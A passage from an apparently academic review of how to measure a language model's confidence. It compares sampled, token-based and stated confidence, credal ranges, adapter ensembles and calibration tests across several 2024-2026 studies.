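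Sampling frequencies add up to 1 automatically, but they failed a different test, which used two-step questions such as "Where was the director of this film born?" Anyone who can answer the whole question can also answer the second step once they know who the director is, so confidence in the whole answer should never exceed confidence in the second step. The frequencies reversed this order on 31 percent of the questions. Some of these reversals may be due to chance. If the model's main answer really comes up 80 percent of the time for both the whole question and the second step, 16 samples of each will show a reversal about 41 percent of the time. Matta and colleagues point out that even a genuine reversal could mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that the sampling frequency is not its credence.

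A more basic problem with token probability is that it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had already given and measured the probability of the same words in different contexts. The average was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. One likely reason is that a model given a bare question tends to start a full sentence, which makes "1847" alone an improbable reply even if the full sentence would almost certainly give that year.

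The change also affected which answers ranked as more probable. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.70, so which measure looks better on average depends on where a researcher reads the token probability. Kim and Kang found the same kind of shift in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

Stated confidence is usually the highest of the three. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) examines models that answered only 16 to 29 percent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Their stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above their average token probability. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, give one near the maximum more than 90 percent of the time. Larger models do better, as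 the GPT-5 results below show, but a user can't assume that a model's stated confidence is the probability it acts on.

### Rewording the question

Rewording a question should not change a credence. Matta and colleagues tested a model on pairs of paraphrased questions. Its sampled confidence differed by 0.16 on average between the two versions, and its stated confidence differed by only 0.025.

Stability alone does not make stated confidence the better measure, because a measure that never changes is also stable. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, keeping the questions fixed and rewording only the instructions, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". Stated confidence hardly changed, even when the model gave an answer with a different meaning. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, confidence differed by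 only about 0.07 more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. If a model answers 1847 on one occasion and 1852 on another, and states 95 percent confidence both times, the user learns little from that figure about either year.

Kim and Kang found something similar when they supplied the answers themselves. Models were barely more confident in a correct answer than in a plausible wrong one, and they favoured their own wrong answers.

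### The number a model acts on

Theories that explain credence through betting suggest another way to choose between the candidates, which is to treat whatever guides the agent's choices as its credence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to the simple choice of whether to answer a question or decline.

Researchers first gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to decline, and recorded each model's stated confidence and a confidence calculated from its token probabilities. They then repeated the questions and allowed the models to decline. GPT-4o declined 57 percent of the questions. Its token-based confidence from the first round predicted which questions it would decline much better than question difficulty did, and it was equally likely to answer or decline when that confidence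 was about 77 percent.

In all four models, stated confidence also helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token-based confidence. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers could estimate both from the model's internal activity just before it answered, and either one added almost no information beyond that activity. They conclude that each measure captures part of a richer internal state.

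Kumaran and colleagues tested whether this state causes the behaviour by altering the state. They measured how Gemma's activity differed between questions where it strongly favoured an answer over declining and questions where it favoured an answer only slightly. They then added this difference to Gemma's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on new questions. The share of questions it declined ranged from 66.5 percent at one extreme of the adjustment to 7.0 percent at the other.

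This is strong evidence that the researchers found something that controls whether the model declines to answer, but weaker evidence that it is confidence. They selected the questions partly by how much probability the model gave to declining, so the difference may encode an inclination to answer. Their further analysis attributes 67 percent of the effect to a shift in confidence, but its measure of confidence includes the probability of declining, which is close to what the analysis is meant to explain. The prediction from the first round is more convincing, because the model had no option to decline when the researchers measured its confidence.

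A number that guides a model's behaviour may still not be on the scale a user expects. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than a given percentage sure. When the threshold was about 46 percent, it answered half the time on questions where its token-based confidence was 80 percent, as if it were much less sure than that measure indicated.

### Learning from examples in a prompt

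A credence should also respond correctly to evidence. An agent with a single probability function who updates by conditioning can't expect her credence to move in a particular direction, which is called the martingale property. With the untested coin, for example, the bettor's 0.5 becomes either 2/3 or 1/3 after one toss, and these two values average 0.5.

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, without further training, and some researchers had proposed that this in-context learning is approximately Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the idea by checking for the martingale property in data where the order of the examples should not matter. They found violations, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. The models they tested are now old, and the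 theoretical question stayed open, with Wakayama and Suzuki arguing in 2025 that in-context learning is provably Bayesian.

If a model fails this test, that counts against treating it as having one probability function that it updates properly, but it doesn't favour a credal set. If an agent conditions every function in her set, each of them has the martingale property, so a credal set describes a model that violates the property no better than a single function does.

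### An ambiguous question or a missing fact

In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) think part of the problem comes from asking models for a single number. Their example is a multiple-choice question about which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. England and Wales hosted it together, and both are options. A model might split its probability evenly between them either because it knows both are right or because it doesn't know the answer.

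In the first case the question is ambiguous. It has several right answers, and more knowledge of cricket won't remove the split between them. The user has to reword the question to say what she meant, or accept any of them. In the second case the question may be clear but the model lacks a fact, so the user would want to look the answer up.

Yang and colleagues call uncertainty that comes from several right answers "first-order" and all other uncertainty "second-order". This is narrower than the usual meaning of the terms, since an ambiguous question involves no chance event like a coin toss. They propose measuring the two separately, using one prompt to ask for a single set of probabilities and others to ask for something less precise.

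### Four ways to ask

If the question has no list of options, the model first writes down every answer that could be correct under a reasonable reading. It then rates each answer in one of these ways:

| Method | What the model gives for each answer | Requirement | Score for the whole question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting prices | The most it would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is correct | Prices add up to exactly $1 | Entropy of the prices |
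| Ranges | The smallest probability it considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible | Lower probabilities add up to at most 1 | 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities |
| Possibility values | How plausible the answer is, from 0 to 1, with a separate value for "some other answer" | None, since a program rescales the values | Second-highest value divided by the highest |
| Repeated numbers | An ordinary probability, requested several times | Probabilities add up to at most 1 | As for ranges, using the lowest figure each answer received |

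A program checks the prices and lower probabilities and asks the model again until they meet the requirement. The fourth method gets its range from how much the model's reports vary. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) takes a related approach that uses several fine-tuned models.

The score for ranges has a simple justification. Take any group of answers. Its lower probability is at least the sum of the lower probabilities inside the group. Its upper probability is at most 1 minus the sum of those outside. The gap between the two can therefore never exceed

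1 − (sum of all the lower probabilities).

In the cricket example, suppose England and Wales are the only possibilities. A model that gives each a range of 0.45 to 0.55 scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and a model that gives each a range of 0.1 to 0.9 scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The consistency check tests only whether the lower probabilities add up to at most 1. For any probability function to fit the ranges, the upper probabilities must also add up to at least 1. Yang and colleagues state this second condition but don't enforce it, because the score doesn't use the upper probabilities. A model could therefore give one of two answers a probability of 0.1 to 0.2 and the other 0.3 to 0.4. These ranges would pass the check with a score of 0.6, which suggests great ignorance, although both ranges are narrow and no probability function over the two answers fits them.

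Another problem is that the prompt allows for ambiguous questions with several equally correct answers, but still requires the prices to add up to $1. If England and Wales are both correct, both tickets pay $1, so a well-informed bettor would value each at $1. The lower probabilities have the same problem, since someone certain that both answers are correct should give each a lower probability of 1. The requirements make sense only if exactly one answer counts, for example if a ticket pays only when its answer is the one on the examiner's sheet.

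### Changing letters

For most real questions nobody knows how uncertain a model ought to be, so Yang and colleagues began with an invented task. A program replaces each letter of a string with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, then moves the last letter to the front. APPLE becomes NCCYR and then RNCCY. The program then makes each letter lower case with probability p, which might give RnCCY. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, up to 80 examples and asked it to transform a new string. Differences in case did not count as errors.

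The experimenters can then change two sources of the model's uncertainty one at a time. More lower-casing increases the number of acceptable versions of the answer, while adding examples makes the rule easier to work out.

In the first test, the model always saw 80 examples while p rose from 0 to 0.5. The uncertainty scores from a plain request for confidence and from betting prices rose roughly in line with p. The scores from ranges and from repeated numbers stayed almost flat, and those from possibility values changed somewhat. In the second test, p stayed at 0.25 while the number of examples grew from 0 to 80. As the model saw more examples, it made fewer errors and gave narrower ranges, but the uncertainty score from the plain request stayed high.

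The ranges therefore reflected missing knowledge and mostly ignored the noise, as Yang and colleagues wanted. But the plain score may not have been wrong. Even someone who knows the rule perfectly can do no better than guess that every letter stays a capital, and for a four-letter string that guess has only a 0.75⁴ chance, or about 32 percent, of being right. If GPT-5 mini counted case as part of the answer, its confidence should have been low even after more examples. A single number might have tracked the errors just as well as the range if the prompt had asked for the probability that the answer was right ignoring case. Yang and colleagues show that the range and the number measured different things here, but not that measuring the model's knowledge of the rule required a range.

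### Questions with real answers

Yang and colleagues then tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 questions from each of three collections, repeating every experiment five times. MMLU-Pro questions are multiple-choice, with one right answer each. AmbigQA and MAQA questions are open-ended, and some are clear while others are ambiguous.

On clear questions, they checked whether each score was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. "Top four" is an existing method in which the model lists its four best guesses with a confidence for each, and the researcher uses only the first confidence. The table gives AUROC:

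| Method | GPT-5: MMLU-Pro | GPT-5: MAQA | GPT-5: AmbigQA | Gemini: MMLU-Pro | Gemini: MAQA | Gemini: AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
| Top four | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Range | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
| Repeated numbers | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |
| Possibility values | 0.874 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.678 |
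| Sampling frequency | 0.765 | 0.643 | 0.588 | 0.638 | 0.648 | 0.558 |

Asking for a range had the best average rank of all the methods tested, but its advantage over a plain request for confidence depended on the model. With GPT-5, ranges did better by 0.003 on MMLU-Pro and 0.013 on MAQA, and worse by 0.004 on AmbigQA. The MMLU-Pro and AmbigQA differences are smaller than the usual variation between repeated runs. With Gemini, ranges did better by 0.04 to 0.05 on all three datasets.

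Part of Gemini's gain may come from having to consider rival answers. The top-four method also requires this, but doesn't ask for a range. It accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.05 improvement on MMLU-Pro and almost none of the improvement on AmbigQA.

The sampling frequency did poorly here, although it was by far the best measure in Matta and colleagues' study. The studies used different models and questions, and Yang and colleagues drew 5 samples per question, while Matta and colleagues drew 16. There may be no single best candidate for credence across all models.

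For this test, Yang and colleagues used the width of the range for the model's chosen answer, not the score for the whole question. Width is an odd guide to whether an answer is right, because a range of 0.45 to 0.55 is narrower than one of 0.7 to 0.9. The method therefore treats the first answer as safer, even though the model gave the second higher probabilities of being right. The method can still work if models usually give narrow ranges to answers they assign probabilities near 1. But in that case a single number from the same reply, such as the lower end of the range, might do as well or better, and the table doesn't include that comparison.

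In a separate test of how well different scores detected ambiguous questions, the entropy of the betting prices did best on both collections with both models. The prices form an ordinary probability function, so this method detected ambiguity without a range. Some of its success may come from the betting prompt, which, unlike the prompt for ranges, includes an instruction to think about unclear wording and several correct answers.

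For questions that might be both ambiguous and beyond the model's knowledge, the researchers multiplied the entropy of the prices by the score from one of the less precise methods. On AmbigQA, this product separated right answers from wrong ones better than the existing methods did. When a question had several correct answers, the test counted only the one in the answer key as right. Asking for ranges took about as much computation as other requests for stated confidence. It took less than half as much as the main existing method for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, which generates clarifications of the question and samples answers to each.

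### Do models follow the worst-case rule?

Yang and colleagues also asked whether a model's reported probabilities explain its choice of answer. Suppose an agent earns $1 for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. If she has a single probability function, she should choose the answer with the highest probability, whereas under the worst-case rule she should choose the one with the highest lower probability.

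On AmbigQA, applying the worst-case rule to the model's stated ranges matched the model's answers more often than choosing the answer with the highest upper probability or using either of two rules based on single probabilities.

This does not show that the models are averse to ambiguity. Choosing one answer from a list always fits some single probability function, namely any function that gives that answer the highest probability, whereas no single probability function fits the usual choices at Ellsberg's urn. The comparison with the two single-probability rules also changes both the rule and the prompt that produced the numbers. Only the comparison between the lower and upper ends uses the same ranges for both rules.

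There is a simpler explanation of the result. If the model has already chosen England, it may give England a high lower probability, such as 60 percent, because that matches its choice. If it also rates many answers as possible, their upper probabilities distinguish them less well. The lower probability would then reflect the model's preference well, whatever rule produced that preference.

### What a stated range might be

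The prompt asks for two numbers per answer, but most of the tests reduce them to one. That is reasonable for deciding which answers to check, but the results are then mainly evidence of a better single score. They don't show that the ranges are accurate. One way to test their accuracy would be to collect the answers with a range near 0.6 to 0.8 and see whether between 60 and 80 percent of them are right. A model could pass this test by always giving a range of 0 to 1, so the ranges would also have to be narrow enough to be useful.

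A more serious concern is that the range may not describe the model's state at all. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews how people express uncertainty. They use round numbers, such as 50 for 47, or phrases such as "60 to 70 percent" to show that they are only estimating. Models learn from text full of these habits, so a model might give a wide range because people usually do so for that kind of question.

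Research shows that a model can know how people use words for probability without reliably using them that way to describe its own uncertainty. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what numbers they associate with 11 expressions, such as "unlikely" and "almost certain". The models' averages closely followed people's. The largest difference was for "possible", which people put at about 37 percent on average and models at about 51 percent.

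Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied how 13 models use phrases that express uncertainty in their answers. They defined a phrase's meaning for each model as how consistent the model's sampled answers were when it used the phrase. For GPT-5, a phrase's meaning on one set of questions predicted the model's consistency with an average error of 0.11 on similar questions and 0.26 on different kinds of questions. For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order across tasks, but for many of them this was largely because sentences without a hedge differed clearly from the rest. If sampling frequency is a poor measure of credence, some of the mismatch may come from the measure instead of the phrases.

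In the letter task, the model's ranges narrowed as it made fewer errors, which is some evidence that they are not just a way of phrasing answers. But the model could have learned that people give narrower ranges after seeing more examples. A good control would be to show it 80 copies of the same example, or 80 pairs of strings with no rule connecting them. A model that reports what it knows should keep its range wide in both cases, while one that responds to the length of the prompt should narrow it. The experimenter could also vary how much the model knows without changing the form of the question, by asking for the birth years of a famous chemist and an obscure one.

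GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer the newest models. Petridis and colleagues were already testing GPT-5.5 in August 2026, when Yang and colleagues presented their paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. No independent replication on newer models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The existing results give little basis for predicting what one would find, since asking for a range clearly improved the detection of wrong answers for Gemini but made almost no difference for GPT-5.

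## Ranges built from disagreement among models

A range that a language model states on request may only imitate how people talk about uncertainty. Researchers can also get a range by training several models for the same task, giving them the same question and comparing their probabilities. Statisticians call such a group of models an ensemble.

### Five models, three summaries

Suppose five models each give a probability that the answer to a question is yes. In one group the models disagree sharply, and in the other they all hedge:

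| | Models that disagree | Models that hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes | 0.98, 0.90, 0.50, 0.10, 0.02 | 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second-order distribution: variance | 0.156 | 0.0002 |
| Second-order distribution: mutual information | 0.56 bits | under 0.001 bits |
| Credal set: range | 0.02 to 0.98 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

Most users of ensembles average the models' probabilities, which makes the two groups look identical. A second-order distribution that gives each model a weight of one fifth distinguishes the groups, as does a credal set containing the five probability functions and all their weighted averages.

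Unlike a set of probabilities, a second-order distribution takes into account how many models give each probability. If four models give 0.9 and one gives 0.1, the range is 0.1 to 0.9 and the mean of the distribution is 0.74. If one gives 0.9 and four give 0.1, the range is the same but the mean is 0.26. A defender of sets can argue that the count reflects how often a researcher happened to train a similar model, which is no evidence about the answer. But ignoring the count lets one badly trained model determine an end of the range.

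### Committing to an answer

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* builds credal sets from LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained while the original model stays frozen. The study trained five adapters per dataset for each of three open-weight models from 2024 (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B). The five differ in their random resample of the same training data, the parts of the network they change and their settings. Where the adapters disagree, the answer depends on choices that the data don't settle.

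For a multiple-choice question, the system works like this:

1. Each adapter gives a probability to every token that could begin the answer.
2. For each token, the system records the lowest and highest of the five probabilities.
3. It rules out any token whose highest probability is below the lowest probability of some other token. This is interval dominance.
4. If one token remains, the system commits to it. Otherwise it presents all that remain.

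The system commits to an answer only when its adapters agree, but they can agree on an answer to which they all give a low probability. If all five adapters give option A a probability of 0.4 and the other three options 0.2 each, the system commits to A, even though every adapter gives a probability of 0.6 that A is wrong.

The researchers tested the system on 500 questions from OBQA, the multiple-choice science questions also used for the random-set models, and 500 from ARC-Challenge, a harder collection. The adapters had trained only on OBQA. The last column shows the accuracy of the average of the same five adapters on the same share of questions, chosen as those where its confidence was highest.

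| Dataset and model | Commits on | Right when it commits | Average of the same adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA, Llama | 83.0% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| OBQA, Gemma | 86.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| OBQA, Qwen | 90.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama | 73.4% | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, Gemma | 88.2% | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen | 89.2% | 91.7% | 90.8% |

The system therefore gave a single answer on 73 to 91 percent of questions, and it was right on 90 to 99 percent of those, with the range rounded outward. When the questions where it gave several options are included, its response contained the right answer 89 to 98 percent of the time and offered 1.1 to 1.5 options on average.

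Each OBQA question comes with a supporting fact. When the researchers corrupted that fact, the system committed to an answer on 65–71 percent of questions, down from 87–92 percent. When it did commit, it was still right 89–96 percent of the time, probably because the models could answer many of the questions without the fact.

### Answers that mean the same

First tokens are a poor guide when a model answers in its own words. In one example, Llama reads a passage about Diwali and has to say what families make for the event. The correct answer is "special holiday meals". The table gives the lowest and highest probability that any of the five adapters gave to each likely first token:

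| First token | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| special | 0.029 | 0.938 |
| Special | 0.013 | 0.847 |
| food | 0.005 | 0.044 |
| They | 0.000 | 0.037 |

All four tokens have a highest probability above 0.029, the largest figure in the "lowest" column, so the system can't choose a single token. The adapters mostly disagree about capitalisation, with three favouring "special" and two favouring "Special".

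The system therefore also compares whole answers. It generates several and tracks the probability each adapter gives them. It drops a partial answer once its highest probability across the adapters falls below the lowest probability of some finished answer, and it follows at most eight partial answers at a time. Each adapter then judges whether two answers mean the same thing, and the system groups them only if all five adapters judge that they do. An adapter's probability for a meaning is the sum of its probabilities for the answers in that group.

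Some probability always belongs to answers that the search did not write out. Because these answers could have any meaning, the system adds this leftover probability to the highest probability of every meaning. It also does not commit to an answer if the leftover could exceed the probability of the chosen meaning. In the Diwali example, the search found five differently worded answers with the same meaning. The adapters gave that meaning probabilities of 0.776 to 0.872, which left 0.128 to 0.224 for other answers, and the system committed.

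The table shows results on CoQA, where a passage contains the answer, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Each range covers the three models.

| Questions | Commits on | Right when it commits | Best answer right, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 31–48% | 91–96% | 74–78% |
| CoQA, corrupted passage | 4–8% | 22–33% | 12–14% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 1–6% | 94–100% | 76–86% |
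| TriviaQA without a passage | 24–46% | 95–96% | 56–77% |

A user would want the drop on CoQA, because the passage no longer supports the answer. But on TriviaQA with a passage, the system declined nearly every question, even though its best answer was usually right. The adapters formatted their answers differently, and the search left almost 80 percent of their probability unexplored.

For written answers, the paper's rule works almost exactly like a threshold of one half, although the paper presents the absence of a threshold as an advantage. If every adapter gives a meaning more than 0.5, no rival can reach 0.5 even with the leftover added, so the system commits. It can commit on a lower figure only if the search has found at least three meanings. In the paper's comparison, the rule and a threshold of one half led to different decisions on only 9 of 2,250 questions.

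A cutoff of one half suits a user for whom a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs κ and declining is worth 0, then the lowest expected value of answering is

p(1 + κ) − κ,

where p is the lowest probability that any adapter gives the answer. The worst-case rule says to answer when this is positive, which means when p is above κ / (1 + κ). With κ = 4 the cutoff is 0.8, and Llama answered 16 percent of the CoQA questions and got all of them right. With κ = 0.5 the cutoff is one third, and it answered 54 percent with 93 percent accuracy.

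### Sets against distributions

The fairest comparison for the credal set is with another summary of the same adapters. The researchers ranked questions by each method's confidence and measured accuracy on the top 80 percent. Across three models and five sets of questions, the credal method beat the better of two scores based on the adapters' average and spread in 10 of 15 comparisons, by at most 3.7 percentage points, and lost the other five by at most 4.5. When the system presented several answers, they were nearly always the ones the average ranked highest, so the rule mainly determined how many to show.

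*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison with image classifiers. The researchers used six kinds of predictive model, such as separately trained networks and single networks that switch off random units on each pass. Each produced between 4 and 10 predictions per picture. The researchers summarized the same predictions both as a second-order distribution with equal weights and as a credal set with a range for each class, so any difference in performance had to come from the method of summarizing.

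They used three methods to reduce each summary to a single score and ran 14 benchmarks. Some tested whether the score could identify pictures that the network would misclassify, and others tested whether it could identify unfamiliar pictures. The table gives detection scores for two of the unfamiliar-picture tests, averaged over the six kinds of model. As before, 50 is no better than guessing.

| Summary | Score | House numbers, after training on CIFAR-10 | Ships from other collections |
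|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Mutual information | 76.6 | 86.9 |
| Distribution | Variance, summed over classes | 76.9 | 86.6 |
| Distribution | Average distance from a central prediction | 81.7 | 88.2 |
| Set | Highest entropy minus lowest | 78.0 | 85.2 |
| Set | Widest gap between upper and lower probability | 80.4 | 87.7 |
| Set | Generalised Hartley measure | 83.0 | 88.6 |

The generalised Hartley measure turns the ranges into masses on groups of classes, as a belief function does, and treats mass on larger groups as greater uncertainty. It did best in the four main detection tests. The distance measure, which uses the distribution, ranked first in the main tests of choosing which pictures to reject, though the differences were tiny.

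The choice of score mattered more than the choice between a set and a distribution. On the house-number data, the best set score beat the best distribution score by 1.3 points, while the best and worst scores for the same kind of summary were about 5 points apart. The popular entropy difference is flawed because, with two classes, it gives a range of 0.5 to 1 the same maximum score as a range of 0 to 1. The Hartley measure avoids this, but calculating it involves every group of classes, which becomes impractical when there are many classes.

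A newer benchmark on ImageNet supports the same conclusion. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that sets and second-order distributions were among the top methods both for rejecting likely mistakes and for detecting unfamiliar pictures. They suggest that how researchers build the ensemble matters more for rejecting mistakes than how they represent its uncertainty. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at rejecting mistakes, but several ensembles clearly beat it at detecting unfamiliar pictures.

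These results give little support to the idea that sets contain information that distributions lack, at least when both come from the same few models. They don't show whether an agent should weight the candidates when choosing, because the tests mostly used each summary to rank pictures by a single number.

### Keeping every model that fits well enough

Five adapters are a convenient sample, but a credal set is supposed to contain every probability function that the evidence does not rule out. Relative likelihood gives an explicit rule for what to rule out. The likelihood L(h) of a model h is the probability that it gives to the observed data, and its relative likelihood is

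γ(h) = L(h) / L(best model).

The set contains every model whose relative likelihood is at least a cutoff α. The driving agent that always took the detour used a set of this kind.

Suppose a coin lands heads 6 times in 10 tosses. The best-fitting chance of heads is 0.6. With α = 0.9, the range is 0.53 to 0.67, which leaves out 0.5 even though a fair coin could easily have produced that result. With α = 0.5, the range is 0.41 to 0.77, and with α = 0.1, it is 0.27 to 0.87. The method needs no starting distribution, but someone still has to choose α.

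A neural network has too many possible settings to check them all. Networks trained in the usual way also tend to end up close to the best fit, so they give a misleadingly narrow range. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) therefore train several networks and stop each at a different relative likelihood, with the stopping points spread between α and 1. They also start each network with a strong bias towards one class, so that the range covers nearly every possible probability at first and narrows as the networks learn.

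They tested the sets on data where many people had labelled each item, treating the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. Lowering α widened the ranges and made the sets contain these probabilities more often, but it also made the sets worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, the detection score fell from 94.8 at α = 1 to 90.6 at α = 0.8 and 58.2 at α = 0.2. When α is low, the set includes networks that fit badly and disagree even about familiar pictures, so disagreement is no longer a useful sign that a picture is unfamiliar. A designer who wants the set to contain the true probabilities may therefore need a different α from one who wants to detect unfamiliar pictures.

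### Can a set be calibrated?

The adapter study grouped its multiple-choice questions by the midpoint of each question's range. In 24 of 30 groups, the share of right answers fell inside the group's average range.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the ranges were 0.40 to 0.48 wide on average across the groups, and accuracy could easily fall inside most of them. The test was harder for the six most confident groups, which held 58 to 88 percent of the questions and had ranges only 0.02 to 0.04 wide. In four of those six, accuracy fell below the range, which indicates overconfidence, though only by a percentage point or two.

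Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, developed a formal test. They call a set calibrated if some weighted average of its members is calibrated, and they let the weights vary from case to case, since one model may be better on some pictures and another on others. The test has three steps:

1. Train a small network to choose the weights, using separate data.
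2. Measure the calibration error of the resulting average on test data.
3. Draw artificial labels from that average many times, as if it were exactly right, and measure the error each time. Reject the set if the real error is larger than 95 percent of the artificial ones.

If the set always contains the true probabilities, then some weighted average of the models' predictions equals them and is calibrated. Failure to find a calibrated average is therefore evidence that the set does not contain the true probabilities in some cases.

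Passing shows much less. Suppose Julie bets only on matches like match C, where the first server's chance of winning is either 0.1 or 0.9, each half of the time. A set that gives every first server a range of 0.4 to 0.6 passes because half of the first servers win and the range includes 0.5, even though the range never includes the true chance.

The test result can also depend on how the tester measures calibration error. Jürgens and colleagues applied the test to ensembles of ten separately trained networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the same type of ensemble passed easily with an error measure based on the logarithm of the probabilities and failed decisively with one based on squared differences.

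### More models, wider ranges

Adding a model to an ensemble can widen the range between the lowest and highest probabilities, but never narrow it. If five models give an answer a probability of 0.9 and a sixth gives it 0.02, the range goes from a single point to 0.02–0.9, while the average falls only to 0.75. With a hundred models at 0.9, adding one at 0.02 would widen the range just as much but barely change the average.

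The adapter study found this in practice. As the number of Llama adapters rose from two to five, the share of CoQA development questions on which the system could commit to a first token fell from 39 to 31, 28 and then 27 percent, even though the models had gained no new evidence about any question. The pattern was less regular for whole answers, because adding an adapter also changes which answers the search finds.

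A range 0.3 wide means little without knowing how many models produced it and how different they were. Two systems with the same training data can report different ranges because one team trained more adapters or varied their settings more. The range shows how sensitive the answer is to the training choices the team varied. It measures the weight of evidence only to the extent that more data would have made those choices matter less.

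### When every model makes the same mistake

Narrow ranges have the opposite problem, since models can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. If a widely copied web page gives the wrong birth year for an obscure chemist, a model may absorb the error in its original training. Five adapters on that model would probably repeat the error with similar confidence, so the range would be narrow and the system would commit to the wrong year. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* acknowledges that errors in the shared model can remain even when every adapter agrees, but does not measure how often this happens.

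After the researchers corrupted the CoQA passages, the three systems still committed to an answer on 37 of 750 questions, and only 11 of those answers matched the original key. Some of the other 26 may have been reasonable readings of a misleading passage, but the adapters' agreement did not show that the passage was misleading.

Adapters can agree because of the model they share. Gemma's adapters, trained only on CoQA, committed on 97 percent of harmful requests and 38 percent of ordinary ones. The committed answers to the harmful requests were refusals, a behavior inherited from Gemma's earlier safety training. That shared behavior was good, but the rule would not distinguish it from a shared falsehood.

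Using models from different developers should help, because their errors overlap less. But the models still learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

### Nothing to check the width against

Researchers can compare a weather forecast with the weather, but Wang and colleagues note that no ground truth is available for how uncertain a model should have been. So they and others test second-order uncertainty through tasks such as detecting unfamiliar pictures.

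Those tasks can give conflicting results, as they did for the relative-likelihood sets. A good score can also reflect something other than a good measure of second-order uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues found that total uncertainty, which includes the first-order part, worked at least as well as second-order uncertainty for choosing which examples people should label next. Yet second-order uncertainty should be the best guide if it is what more data would remove. On their tabular data, most methods did no better than an ordinary network that picked its examples at random.

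Data with many human labels per item are a partial substitute, because they allow a direct check of whether a set contains the observed proportions. This check concerns only the first-order probabilities. It can show that a set is too narrow or in the wrong place, but a range of 0 to 1 always passes, and we can't determine from the labels how much narrower it should have been.

Even this substitute is unavailable for factual questions, because the only "true" probabilities are 0 and 1. If five models all gave the chemist's actual birth year a probability of 0.9, they would fail the check because their set of probabilities does not contain 1.
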